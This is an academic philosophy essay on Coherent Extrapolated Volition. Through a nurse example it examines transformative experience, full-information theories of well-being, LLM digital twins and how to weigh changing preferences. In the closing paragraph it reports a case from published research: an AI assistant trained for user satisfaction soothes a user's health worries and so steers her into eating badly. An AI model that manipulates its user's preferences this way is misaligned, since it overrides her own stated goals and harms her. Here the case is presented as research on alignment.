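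None of this proves the later self wrong. If nobody hears her prayers, the later self has stopped seeing something that was never there. A new sensibility also doesn't always replace the old one. People who live in two very different communities sometimes keep a separate sense of humour or propriety for each, and nostalgia would be hard to explain if nothing of an earlier outlook survived.

An AI could also let the idealized self consult an exact model of the original nurse instead of relying on anything like human memory, which would avoid the errors that Levine and colleagues found. The idealized self would then know precisely how strongly the nurse feels about prayer, but could still treat the feeling as a quirk, because an accurate record of an attitude doesn't make the attitude seem justified.

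### Evidence without witnesses

The usual replies to Paul rely on evidence about people who have already changed. Customers of the Mystery Closet can report that they enjoyed it, and parents can say how they value having children. Paul (2019) questions whether anyone should make an irreversible choice on such evidence, but her prospective vampire can at least consult existing vampires. The nurse can't consult anyone who has undergone the change she is considering, because no human has studied for three centuries.

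The nurse might reason from similar experiences. Zimmerman and Ullman (2020), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argue that people can make informed decisions about unfamiliar things. Someone who has eaten only green and red grapes can reasonably expect that a yellow one won't taste wildly different. The nurse knows former believers and elderly nuns, and she has read about scholars who changed their minds late in life. Sharadin (2015) adds that people can often predict the ordinary circumstances of a new life, such as a parent's lack of sleep, and already know what those are like from other experiences. The nurse could predict that her later self would have outlived everyone she loves, and she knows grief from the ward.

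She can learn something about the first few decades from these comparisons. Beyond that, she has to assume that a mind keeps developing as it did within an ordinary lifespan, or that it eventually settles down. Unlike the taste of a yellow grape, which she can estimate from similar fruits she has tasted, the three-hundredth year is far outside any life she has observed.

A decision theorist can still set up the problem. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, explains how to include uncertainty about one's own values among the possible states of the world. In his simplified example, 10 percent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12. Someone certain of being able to adopt, who takes these proportions as her own probabilities, gets an expected value of

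0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If staying childless is worth 0 to the prospective parent, she should stay childless. The nurse could do a similar calculation for acting on her later self's wishes, but she would have to make up the proportions, whereas the parent's are drawn from other parents.

Moss holds that a probability gives a person a reason to act only if it amounts to knowledge. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural has figures taken from real data, but she can't tell which of them applies to her. On Moss's view, a probability based on those figures therefore doesn't amount to knowledge and gives her no reason to act. Moss adds that higher stakes oblige her to rule out more of the other groups she might belong to.

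According to Moss, a person in this position should work with the whole range of probabilities her knowledge leaves open. Pettigrew notes that decision theorists disagree about which options she may then choose. Permissive theories allow any option that is best on at least one probability in the range, while strict theories allow only an option that is best on all of them. The nurse's range might run from near certainty that study would make her wiser to near certainty that it would merely make her different. A permissive theory would then let her either sign the operators' form or refuse it, and a strict one would permit neither.

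Pettigrew objects that Moss's argument applies far beyond transformative experience. A doctor may know that a treatment cured 98 percent of trial patients and left the other 2 percent much worse. With so much at stake, she can't rule out that her patient belongs to a group for which the treatment usually fails, so by Moss's standard the trial gives her no reason to prescribe it. If that seems absurd, the standard is too strict. Pettigrew doesn't say whether it is too strict, because his point is that the problem isn't limited to transformative choices.

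The nurse's difficulty remains even without Moss's standard. The doctor is unsure which of several groups her patient resembles, but each group has members, and a further trial could compare the groups. The nurse's later self would belong to a group that has no members yet, so she is more like a doctor asked to prescribe a drug that nobody has ever taken.

### AI models that predict individuals

A sufficiently good model of the nurse might replace the missing witnesses, and researchers have begun to build models of individuals. A digital twin is a language model that receives a long record of one person's answers and tries to answer new questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two large projects. Park and colleagues (2024) modelled 1,052 people from long interviews. When the twins also had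 survey data, they matched people's answers to a social survey 86 percent as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Toubia and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each. Their twins were 71.7 percent accurate on answers they had not seen, which is about 87.7 percent of people's consistency with their own earlier answers.

Despite these figures, the twins did poorly on a narrower test that Wang and colleagues ran with Toubia's data. The test used 12 behavioural experiments that gave people different versions of a task, and measured whether the twins' answers predicted who would answer unusually high or low among people who saw the same version. The median correlation between people and their twins was 0.028, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In an experiment on how wording affects choices, the twins reproduced the average effect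 fairly well (0.941 in standard units, against 0.761 for the people), but the correlation was 0.003, so randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would have made almost no difference to how well they predicted individual differences.

Twins can still have high overall accuracy despite this, because a twin can often be right by giving the answer most people would give. Humanity's average might be enough for some of CEV's purposes, but it helps the nurse little if her later self is meant to represent her in particular.

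Those twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and much stronger models are now available. Wang and colleagues also tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about how American partisans think the other party sees them. Newer models and fuller profiles improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would still need to ask. Future models may do much better, so the case against trusting an extrapolation shouldn't depend on current error rates.

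A better reason for doubt is that a model could predict all of the nurse's present answers and still extrapolate her wrongly. Suppose two models both predict that she will refuse a procedure tomorrow. In one, her refusal depends entirely on God's command, and in the other, it rests on her own sense that the body is sacred. They make the same predictions about everything she will say while she believes, and differ only when the AI takes her belief away. Asking her about more hypothetical cases might help show which model is right, but only if she can predict how she would react, which is the ability Paul doubts.

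Researchers can test extrapolation directly over short periods. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it had studied the issue, and after a three-day session. The researchers built AI agents from survey respondents' records, matched them to the panel by initial opinion, sex and age, and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Letting them debate did not consistently bring them closer to the panel than having each one reason alone.

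*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trained models on how values in China and the United States had shifted between successive waves of a survey, then had them predict the next wave. This is closer to what CEV requires than predicting present answers, but the predictions were about groups, looked only one wave ahead, and could be checked against people's real answers.

No such check exists for the nurse's three-hundredth year. Wang and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem. They measured the models' errors on people who had answered the questions about partisanship, and used those errors to correct predictions for a second sample who had never answered them. They don't claim the corrected predictions were accurate, because they couldn't confirm that the errors were the same in both samples. Any correction to a model of the nurse's later self would have to come from people who have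 lived ordinary lives, and the later self differs from them far more than one sample of Americans differs from another. A model that can't predict how people will change in three days deserves little trust about three centuries, so short-term tests can still expose a bad model.

### Extrapolation that nobody lives through

A powerful reply is that nobody would actually undergo the changes. Paul's argument concerns a person who has to decide whether to live through an experience. The AI would only work out what the nurse would want if she had lived through it, and Yudkowsky hopes to keep its model of her from being conscious. An engineer can similarly calculate how a bridge would behave in an earthquake without shaking it. The nurse could also benefit from the result without knowing what three centuries of study would be like.

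The reply shows that Paul's argument can't be applied to extrapolation without changes, because the nurse will not live those centuries. If she hesitates over the form only because she can't imagine so long a life, she is worrying about something that won't happen to her.

However, what the AI does still depends on a life that nobody lives. Sometimes the nurse could judge the result for herself, as Lonnie could judge the advice about fluids. For example, her later self might want her off the ward because the work is damaging her back. She can check that reason, so it hardly matters how the AI arrived at it. But if the reason depends on an experience she has never had, or on values she doesn't share, she may not be able to judge it even after an explanation. She would face the same problem whether a person had that experience or a computer predicted its effects.

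The lack of a living subject also makes the prediction harder to check. A model might in principle predict what centuries of experience would do to someone's wishes without having any experiences, just as a doctor can predict that a drug will cause nausea without feeling sick. But doctors learned which drugs cause nausea from patients who took them. If lives that long are only ever computed, nobody finds out whether the predictions were right.

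The nurse would live through whatever the AI did next. Suppose it arranges her transfer to an office job because her later self would want that. Sitting with the dying may be a large part of her faith, and a year away from them could teach her things about herself that she couldn't have imagined and change what she cares about. Paul's argument applies to that change without modification.

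## Whether a fully informed self can judge for the person

Even if the operators could predict the nurse's three-hundredth year perfectly, and so knew what her later self wanted for her, that self might still be a poor judge of her life. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), raised this problem about twenty years before Paul's book. Sobel argued that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and Rosati argued that only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate a given life. Both asked what an advisor would have to be like to understand every life open to someone, and whether that advisor's wishes would still be a guide to the person's good.

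### Wishes with no hold on the person

One of Rosati's arguments assumes that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates the argument with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. An advisor who fully understood her life would have to know how her remarks feel to her friends, which requires empathy. The advisor might then want her to keep quiet. But if she lacks empathy, the advisor's wish may not move her, just as a man who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of him wants him to.

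Rosati's requirement is a form of internalism, the view that nothing is good for a person unless it can matter to her. As Shemmer sets it out, the tactless woman meets the requirement if learning that she would want to be tactful with full information motivates her to some degree, even if she doesn't want to be tactful now. Shemmer reports that Rosati was unsure how much the argument proves, and that she allows that the advisor's wishes can have authority if they address the concerns that made the person look for a better-informed view. A tactless woman who keeps losing friends has such a concern if she wonders why, but if she has never wondered, the advisor has little to appeal to.

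Rosati objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't help her ask what kind of person to be, because her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that her ideals are already among her motives, so the advisor can appeal to them. For example, a tactless woman who admires considerate people has a reason of her own to listen to a considerate advisor. CEV also relies on a person's ideals when it lets Fred's wish to outgrow his hatred overrule his wish to kill Steve.

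This reply only partly helps the nurse, because two of the ideals that motivate her favour different later selves. Her ideal of honesty might lead her to take a well-informed sceptic seriously, but her ideal of faithfulness might lead her to distrust the same person.

Beaulieu also argues that becoming fully informed changes a person for the better, so the changes don't undermine her informed self's authority. But if a person's good is defined by what her informed self would want, the changes can be judged good for her only by the standard of a self who has already undergone them.

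Shemmer finds a similar circularity elsewhere in the theory. Railton's advisor has to adjust its own desires to suit the actual person, but Railton's formula doesn't specify how. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, this desire reflects John's goals, and cleaning the path may do the neighbour no good. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

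Shemmer therefore proposes a constraint that doesn't mention the person's good. The advisor may give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, meaning that someone she has good reason to trust could see why it makes sense, and any other advice is an imposition. By this standard, the nurse could accept a transfer if an experienced colleague understood the reasons for it. If only a three-hundred-year-old could understand them, she would first need good reason to trust such a person.

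### An advisor with no character of its own

Rosati also argues that the idea of such an advisor is incoherent. A person's tastes stay the same whether she eats liquorice or peach ice cream, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already the right sort of person for it. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to lack a settled personality, and so would have no basis for preferring one to the other.

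Shemmer, who thinks the argument succeeds against the usual version of the theory, describes it as a conflict between points of view. To rank two ways of experiencing an event, the advisor would have to occupy both points of view at once, and occupying one excludes the other. But people can compare two ice creams from memory without tasting both at once. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, Beaulieu replies along these lines that a good enough memory would let the advisor appreciate differing viewpoints. Memory may work less well for a life of prayer than for ice cream, if a self that remembers praying can no longer see it as speaking to anyone.

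Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also points out that both her arguments apply only to theories on which the advisor is fully informed about a person's options, not to theories on which it knows everything *the person is capable of knowing*. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account based on what she calls "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and has the available information. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* likewise distinguishes theories based on informed preferences from those based on ideal ones, and defends the informed kind.

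Defenders of CEV can't easily adopt this position, because what the nurse is capable of knowing depends on her brain and how long she has to use it, and CEV adds to both. Consulting her on a calm day with the facts in front of her would avoid Rosati's arguments, but it would leave out most of what CEV was designed to add.

CEV can avoid the chameleon in another way. Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish an idealized agent in the narrow sense, which is stipulated to have certain perfections, from an extrapolated agent, which is what the actual person would become through certain changes. CEV uses extrapolation. Each of the nurse's later selves has a definite character because she has followed one path. But neither can fully appreciate the other's life from inside, and they disagree about what the nurse should do.

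### Too many voices

Sobel concluded that full-information accounts are unworkable. One of his four objections is that they produce too many advisors, since a person's outlook changes over her life and she would become a different advisor depending on the age at which she was fully informed. If the nurse were fully informed at 22, just out of training, she might become an advisor who wants her to take risks, but if she were fully informed at 60, after her husband's death, she might become one who wants her to stay close to her sister.

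Muehlhauser and crazy88, who test each of Sobel's objections against CEV, consider three ways to handle possible disagreement among the advisors. One could give priority to the advisor from a single moment, but any choice of moment seems arbitrary. One could combine the advisors' views, but this requires a way to weigh one advisor's preferences against another's, and philosophers and economists have long had trouble making such comparisons between people. Or one could assume that the advisors would all agree, but that assumption would need its own defence.

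Torekp, a commenter on Gwern's post, would accept the disagreement. An account of a person's good doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head as bald or not bald. If some of the nurse's informed selves recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable for her. This is plausible as an account of her good. However, an AI deciding whether to arrange her transfer needs a rule for cases in which her selves disagree, because leaving her where she is would also be a decision.

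### Living every life

Two more of Sobel's objections concern how an advisor could get the experience it needs. It can't live one life after another, because the earlier lives would affect how it experienced the later ones. In his 2009 paper, Sobel recalls his example of first kisses. After many of them, the advisor could no longer experience a kiss the way someone who had never kissed anyone would. Sobel thinks the most plausible remedy is amnesia, with the advisor living a life, forgetting it, living the next, and recovering all its memories at the end.

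Sobel objects that this remedy creates new problems. Once the memories return, the advisor sees each life from an outlook shaped by all the others. Suddenly recalling a life from that outlook may be so unlike living it that the advisor misjudges that life. The process might also drive the advisor insane.

Stipulating that the advisor stays sane may not help, because, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out, any self similar enough to the person to set the standard for her good might go mad, in which case there would be no suitable advisor. Gwern regards the worry about madness as anthropomorphic, because a sufficiently powerful agent need not share human weaknesses. That may well be right about the agent, but the less the advisor shares the nurse's weaknesses, the less obvious it is that its preferences have any bearing on her good. Making the advisor tougher therefore helps with Sobel's objection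 but strengthens Rosati's.

A better reply may be that the advisor doesn't have to live these lives. According to Gwern, Anton Tupa argues in a 2006 thesis that an agent could assess a life flawlessly from facts about it, without taking the viewpoint of the person living it. The customers of the Mystery Closet gave Mary much the same kind of evidence. Yudkowsky also doubts that the best judgement of a life is always the one a person would make after living it, since a heroin addict would recommend heroin. If this is right, the advisor doesn't need amnesia, because it can compare lives it hasn't lived. It would judge them by description, as the nurse does now, but its descriptions would be far better than hers.

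### Judges who can make mistakes

Gwern traces much of the difficulty to the premise that the judge must never err. Without that premise, an advisor with amnesia can be worth consulting even if it occasionally contradicts itself, and so can an advisor whose earlier kisses have spoiled its experience of later ones.

Gwern strengthens Sobel's argument with a result from computer science to show how demanding the premise is. Rice's theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If we think of lives as programs and goodness as such a property, no judge can be right about every life. But this would count equally against anyone who tried to follow a moral theory infallibly. A utilitarian might discover a bomb that will destroy a planet if a certain program ever finishes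 running, and be unable to work out whether it will. Human lives end, so they aren't much like programs that may run forever, but the example still shows that infallibility is too much to ask.

A judge who can't rank every pair of lives may still rank many of them. Steven, another commenter on the post, imagines Alice and Bob, who each live for one day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, while angry baboons beat Bob up all day. We can say whose life was better without consulting an infallible advisor.

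Muehlhauser and crazy88 similarly reply that CEV only estimates a person's good, so it can tolerate some mistakes. But an estimate can be slightly wrong only if there is a right answer. Someone who thinks the nurse's good depends on God, or on facts about her body and circumstances, can treat her later self as a fallible source of evidence. On Arbital's account, the right answer is whatever the extrapolation yields, so if the extrapolation leads to several conflicting selves, there may be no single answer for the AI's model to approximate.

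Consulting many advisors may help if their mistakes differ, with some too cautious and others too bold. But if everyone who lives for centuries becomes impatient with ordinary work, a thousand such advisors will all make the same mistake about the nurse's job.

### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a way to consult many advisors, inspired by an idea Nick Bostrom had in 2009. An AI would simulate versions of a person extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament, where they could vote and trade with one another. No member would have to live more than one life, so none would need amnesia.

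Trading could help the nurse. Suppose her parliament contains only sceptics and strict believers. The sceptics put a value of 10 on her taking up the work she now refuses and 0 on her leaving the ward, and the believers do the opposite. Each side puts a value of 6 on leaving her as she is. If they can't agree, they will draw lots, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the seats. With half the seats, each side can expect

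0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

from the draw, so both would prefer to leave her as she is. Each side compares only its own numbers, so nobody has to decide whether a sceptic's 6 is worth as much as a believer's. This partly answers the worry about trading one advisor's preferences against another's.

The result still depends on which possible selves get seats. If sceptics hold 70 percent of them, they can expect 7 from the draw and have no reason to accept 6. The operators could produce that majority by simulating more paths through philosophy departments than through convents. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give a more extreme example. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random might lead to "a vote by the mad". It isn't clear why a vote among a person's possible selves should settle how to weigh their interests, since people don't usually think a vote among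 citizens does that for citizens.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 also accept that the parliament doesn't fully answer Sobel. If some lives can be evaluated only from experience, no member can compare its life with all the others, so members may overvalue or undervalue parts of their lives. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think this might defeat a definition of a person's good, but for CEV the question is whether the members together know enough to produce a good outcome. They add that the simulations may need to be quite accurate, which raises the question of what the operators would owe the simulated selves.

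Yudkowsky calls Bostrom's parliament the best model so far for this problem, and notes that his own 2004 essay already proposed looking at a spread of possible extrapolations. He thinks the only limit on the number of voices is how many the available hardware can model. More voices would better show the range of selves the nurse could become, but she would still need a reason to follow the majority.

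### An advisor who finds ordinary life unbearable

Sobel's remaining objection is that an advisor used to a perfect existence might think the actual person so limited that she would be better off dead. Someone who suffers severe mental damage in an accident may judge her life afterwards by what she has lost, even if it is still good by other standards. The advisor might judge the nurse's life the same way. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that Sobel is worried that comparison with its own life would bias the advisor's judgement, and that he isn't claiming death can never be good for a person. They acknowledge that it is unclear how a parliament would help, since all its members might share the bias.

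Yudkowsky's reply draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make choices. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, and losses typically weigh 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. Suppose the advisor's life is worth 100, the nurse's is worth 20, and any life above 0 is worth living. If the advisor measures from its own position and doubles losses, it values the nurse's life at

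2 × (20 − 100) = −160.

The advisor might conclude that she would be better off dead, although a life worth 20 is worth living.

Yudkowsky points out that judgements of this kind are already inconsistent, since experimenters can manipulate people into preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. So to get consistent preferences from a person, the AI would have to replace her judgements of gain and loss with values for the outcomes themselves. It would also give the extrapolated self an accurate model of the original person. That self would then value the nurse's life at 20 and know that she would experience an improvement to 30 as a real gain.

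If the extrapolation worked this way, it would remove the bias Sobel describes. But the advisor might have changed its mind about what makes life worth living. If it had come to believe that a life without higher mathematics is hardly worth having, it could value the nurse's life at −5 without comparing it to its own. It might know exactly how contented she is and still think her contentment counts for little.

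Such an advisor might want to improve the nurse's life rather than end it, perhaps by raising her to its own level. That would be kinder, but it would require her to undergo the change she can't assess.

### Why idealize at all

All these problems arise from consulting someone other than the actual person. A subjectivist, who holds that things are good for a person because she wants them, could avoid these problems by relying on her actual desires. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good reason to do anything else, even though actual desires often give implausible results. We charge a watch's battery to make the watch more accurate, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct, and accuracy would be no reason to charge the battery. Similarly, Enoch argues, improving someone's desires makes sense if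 they are a guide to what is independently good for her, but subjectivists think nothing is good for her independently of her desires.

People who use an idealized self only as evidence can accept Enoch's comparison with a watch, because they idealize to make that evidence more accurate. Sobel's 2009 paper offers a reply for those who define a person's good by the idealized self. He argues that idealizing is meant to give the person an accurate understanding of what each option would be like. If she wants something because she has a false picture of it, she wants the option as she imagines it, not as it is. *On the limits of idealized values* has an example that fits this argument. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot with no consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way.

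Sobel compares idealizing to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. Experts might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can do this without knowing or caring which flavour will win. They are trying to show her clearly how each flavour tastes to her, and her own preference then determines the winner. The result doesn't have to seem alien to her, either. If she would love butter pecan once she tried it, it suits her even though she doesn't want it now.

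This is a good reason for some of the changes that CEV makes, such as correcting Fred's belief about the boxes or helping someone imagine vividly what a different job would be like. It also supports making her think faster, if she needs more thought to understand what an option involves. It gives much less support to changing what she cares about. Cleansing a taster's palate helps us find out which ice cream she likes, but if we gave her new taste buds, we would find out what someone with those taste buds likes.

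After centuries of study, the nurse's later self might understand her options better than she does and also want different things from them. If fully understanding a life requires some change in what she cares about, Sobel's reason can justify that change, but not any further change. If two methods would give her an equally accurate understanding of her options, the operators should use the one that changes her less.

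The reason also doesn't require anyone to know everything, since a person can understand what an option would be like without doing so. Sobel notes that David Lewis requires only accurate powers of imagination, and Bernard Williams only freedom from false beliefs. He adds that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't forecast accurately. His own 1994 objections therefore still matter, because they cast doubt on whether any one advisor could accurately forecast every life. Sobel says he hasn't answered all of them, though he still thinks informed-desire accounts are the most plausible available.

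Other parts of CEV need a different justification. The clause "more the people we wished we were" relies on a person's own ideals, as Beaulieu's reply does. Having "grown up farther together" might help people notice one another's mistakes, but it might also teach them to want what their companions want, and Sobel's reason supports only the first effect.

The nurse's faith is a harder case, because whether God exists affects what her options are really like. If nobody hears her prayers, praying before a shift isn't what she takes it to be, just as Doggo isn't a puppy. Sobel's reason would therefore support correcting her belief if the AI knew the truth, but it gives her much less reason to follow a later self that has studied the question for three centuries and may still be wrong.

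## Which preferences should count when preferences change

Suppose the AI could show the nurse exactly what would follow from staying on the ward or transferring to an office job. If she stays, she will keep her faith and her present values for the rest of her working life. If she moves, she will lose her faith within five years, come to love organising rotas and budgets, and be very good at it. She now has no false beliefs about either life and nothing left to imagine, but she still has to decide whether to judge them by the values she has or the values she would acquire.

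### Present values or later ones

Pettigrew came to this question while deciding whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and begin to value time with their child above time with their friends, and he knew the same might happen to him. Under standard decision theory, people should choose based on what they believe and value, but the theory doesn't specify which values to use when those values change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) collects cases that challenge the obvious answers.

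Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so paying for it because of his present tastes looks foolish. Someone who favours present values can reply that Erik now wants to enjoy himself, which gives him no reason to buy a trip he won't enjoy. Fernando's scheme lets him bind himself to giving a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. His case is harder to answer in the same way, because he and his retired self disagree about where the money should go, and he isn't wrong about what he will enjoy.

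Choosing by later values has its own problems. Cheragh has had a great novel in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that the book falls short of them, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the book would have met, and will wish she had written it. A rule of choosing only what she will later be glad of therefore rules out both options. A person may also approve of a past choice only because it gave her the values she now judges it by, a worry that Pettigrew, in a paper on nudges, takes up from Paul and Sunstein.

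### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew proposes counting the preferences of every self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post written after the book, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. Each self has a value function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the person should choose by a weighted average of these functions. A University of Bristol summary of the project compares this to combining many climate scientists' judgements into one estimate of future sea level.

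*Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* quotes the rule's published wording, in which the average for each outcome covers the person's utilities "within that state". So an outcome is judged only by the selves who would exist if it came about. The office self's preferences don't count toward the average for the life in which the nurse stays on the ward, because that life has no office self.

Suppose that staying scores 10 by her present values, which would last. Moving scores 2 by her present values and 14 by the values she would have later. Let *w* be the weight on her present values, so that the later values get 1 − *w*. Staying is worth

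10*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10,

whatever the weight. Moving is worth

2*w* + 14(1 − *w*) = 14 − 12*w*,

which is more than 10 only if *w* is below one third. If she counts both sets of values equally, moving is worth 8 and she should stay. If she gives her present values a quarter of the weight, moving is worth 11 and she should go.

The decision therefore depends on how she sets the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that most people care far more about their near-future selves than their distant ones and rarely consider their past selves. It contrasts this with the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's view that people should not discount the past or the distant future.

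One neutral method is to weight each set of values by the number of years the nurse holds it. Suppose she has been an adult believer for 20 years, would keep her present values for 5 years after the move, and would then work for 25 years with the new ones. If only future years count, *w* is 5/30, moving is worth 12, and she should go. If past years count too, *w* is 25/50, moving is worth 8, and she should stay. It is hard to say which is right. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest and now wants to study physics. If she were offered places in a band and at a university on the same day, it would be odd for her to join the band because she used to want that for so long. But ignoring past years would also mean giving no weight to the nurse's 20 years of prayer.

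Counting years would also give an enormous advantage to a self that lasted for centuries, but this doesn't help CEV because the AI only models that self. The nurse won't become it, so it doesn't exist in any of the outcomes she is choosing between, and Pettigrew's rule gives it no weight. Rachael Briggs's alternative seems to have the same result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some time over those she would have had only in other circumstances, without favouring present preferences over future ones. On either view, the wishes of a merely modelled self might be evidence about what is good for the nurse, but they are not among the preferences she has to balance.

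### Comparing one self's numbers with another's

Paul made two criticisms of Pettigrew's account in a 2022 review, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes. One is that the account treats a person's future selves like other people. Economists use formulas like its weighted average to combine the preferences of a group, whereas someone deciding about her own life wants to know how to see a changed future as *hers*. Pettigrew openly treats a person's selves as a collective, so that description alone is unlikely to move him. But the criticism does show that the nurse needs a reason to compromise with her later self, as well as a formula for doing it. If a stranger would get 14 from the nurse's transfer, the nurse wouldn't ordinarily have to count that against her own life's work. Whether she has a reason to count it for her later self depends partly on whether that self is the same person.

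Paul also objects that the formula requires comparisons between selves, which may be meaningless. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult. Suppose a woman rates her life at 8 out of 10, loses the use of her legs, and a few years later rates it at 8 again. Her life may be as good as it was, or she may now be using the scale differently.

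The numbers in a value function are like temperatures. The hotter of two days has the higher number in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the scales have different zeros and different-sized degrees, so nobody can average 20 °C and 68 °F without converting one of them. Similarly, the nurse's present and later values might each rank her options, with no obvious way to convert a 14 on one scale into a number on the other.

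Pettigrew considers several methods of conversion. The one he calls the Zero-One Rule sets the worst outcome for each self at 0 and the best at 1. This is simple, but it would give a self who cares only mildly about everything the same influence as one with passionate commitments. His preferred method, the Matching Intervals Solution, tries to scale the functions to each other by finding a difference in value that is the same size for both selves. For instance, the nurse might assume that a week of toothache is equally bad for her before and after the change. If avoiding it is worth 1 point by her present values and 2 points by her later ones, then each later point is worth half a present point. Provided that zero means the same on both scales, the later 14 is worth 7. Moving is then worth

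2*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 5*w*,

which is never more than 7, so she should stay whatever the weights.

The conversion can thus determine the choice before anyone has discussed how much the future should count. In this example, moving can score higher only if the later life is worth more than 10 on the common scale. The toothache is a reasonable basis for comparing the nurse with herself five years later, but a poor one for comparing her with a self that has studied for three centuries and may regard a week of pain as trivial. Pettigrew's method needs something that both selves care about equally, and this becomes harder to find as the transformation gets larger.

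The difficulty of comparing present and later preferences isn't a reason to ignore the later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes wide agreement that some comparison must be possible if future preferences are to matter, and few people think that saving for retirement is a mistake. We do make rough comparisons with our later selves, and these may be enough when the options differ greatly.

### Letting present values judge

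Yudkowsky remarks that a heroin addict would recommend heroin. He wants an AI to know how an addicted version of himself would feel, but not to treat this as a reason to give him heroin. He therefore suggests that an extrapolation should work out how his *current* values judge the experiences he might have. These include his current values about having new desires and seeing them satisfied. He contrasts this with what he calls direct empathy, in which the extrapolation adopts a future self's urges at full strength.

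A weighted sum is vulnerable to exactly this. Suppose that staying off heroin scores 10 by both present and later values, and that becoming an addict with a steady supply scores −20 by present values and 100 by the addict's. Even if the present values get 70 percent of the weight, addiction is worth

0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 100 = 16,

and so it wins. Someone who accepts the weighted sum could say that the addict's 100 is really a much smaller number on a common scale, or that addicted selves should get almost no weight. Both are plausible, but they need support from something other than the fact that we disapprove of addiction now. Otherwise present values are already deciding which later selves to count.

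Judging by present values still takes the future into account, because most people now want their later selves to be content, even with things they don't care for today. The 2 that the nurse gives to the office life should therefore already include the value she now places on her later self loving the work. She should not add another 14 just because her later self would feel strongly. Similarly, a parent may pay for a child's drum lessons out of love for the child, without liking drums or caring about them as much as the child does.

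A person's present values can also favour changing those values. Giang, an example from Pettigrew, values seriousness above everything and can't see the point of frivolity, yet wishes he valued frivolity a little more. His friend Gail has the balance he wants, and he expects to become more like her if they spend more time together. His present wish to change gives him a reason to change, just as Fred's wish to outgrow his hatred does. The nurse could have a similar wish if she admired colleagues who had left the ward and made the whole hospital kinder.

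The drawback of this view is that it gives great authority to whatever values a person happens to have when asked. People raised to think little of themselves may have no present wish to think better of themselves. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have solved this. He says his suggestion leaves the difficulty inside the extrapolation, which would have to reproduce his care for his future selves without simply adopting their desires.

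If the nurse's present values determine which preferences count, idealization can still give her an accurate picture of her options, which is what Sobel's reason supports. It can also show her when two of her plans conflict and what her own ideals require of her, including ideals she fails to live up to. But it can't replace her values with new ones merely because a longer life would have produced them.

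This removes much, but not all, of the authority of long-distance extrapolation. The nurse might care most about doing what is truly right, whatever that turns out to be. She would then have a present reason to listen to a self that had thought about the question for longer, just as she would have reason to listen to a wise friend. But she would treat its view only as evidence, and a strong desire that it couldn't explain to her would count for very little.

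### An AI that can change the preferences it serves

So far the nurse has been choosing for herself. An AI that chooses for her may also influence what she wants, so it could satisfy her without helping her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more in the long run than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling happy about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

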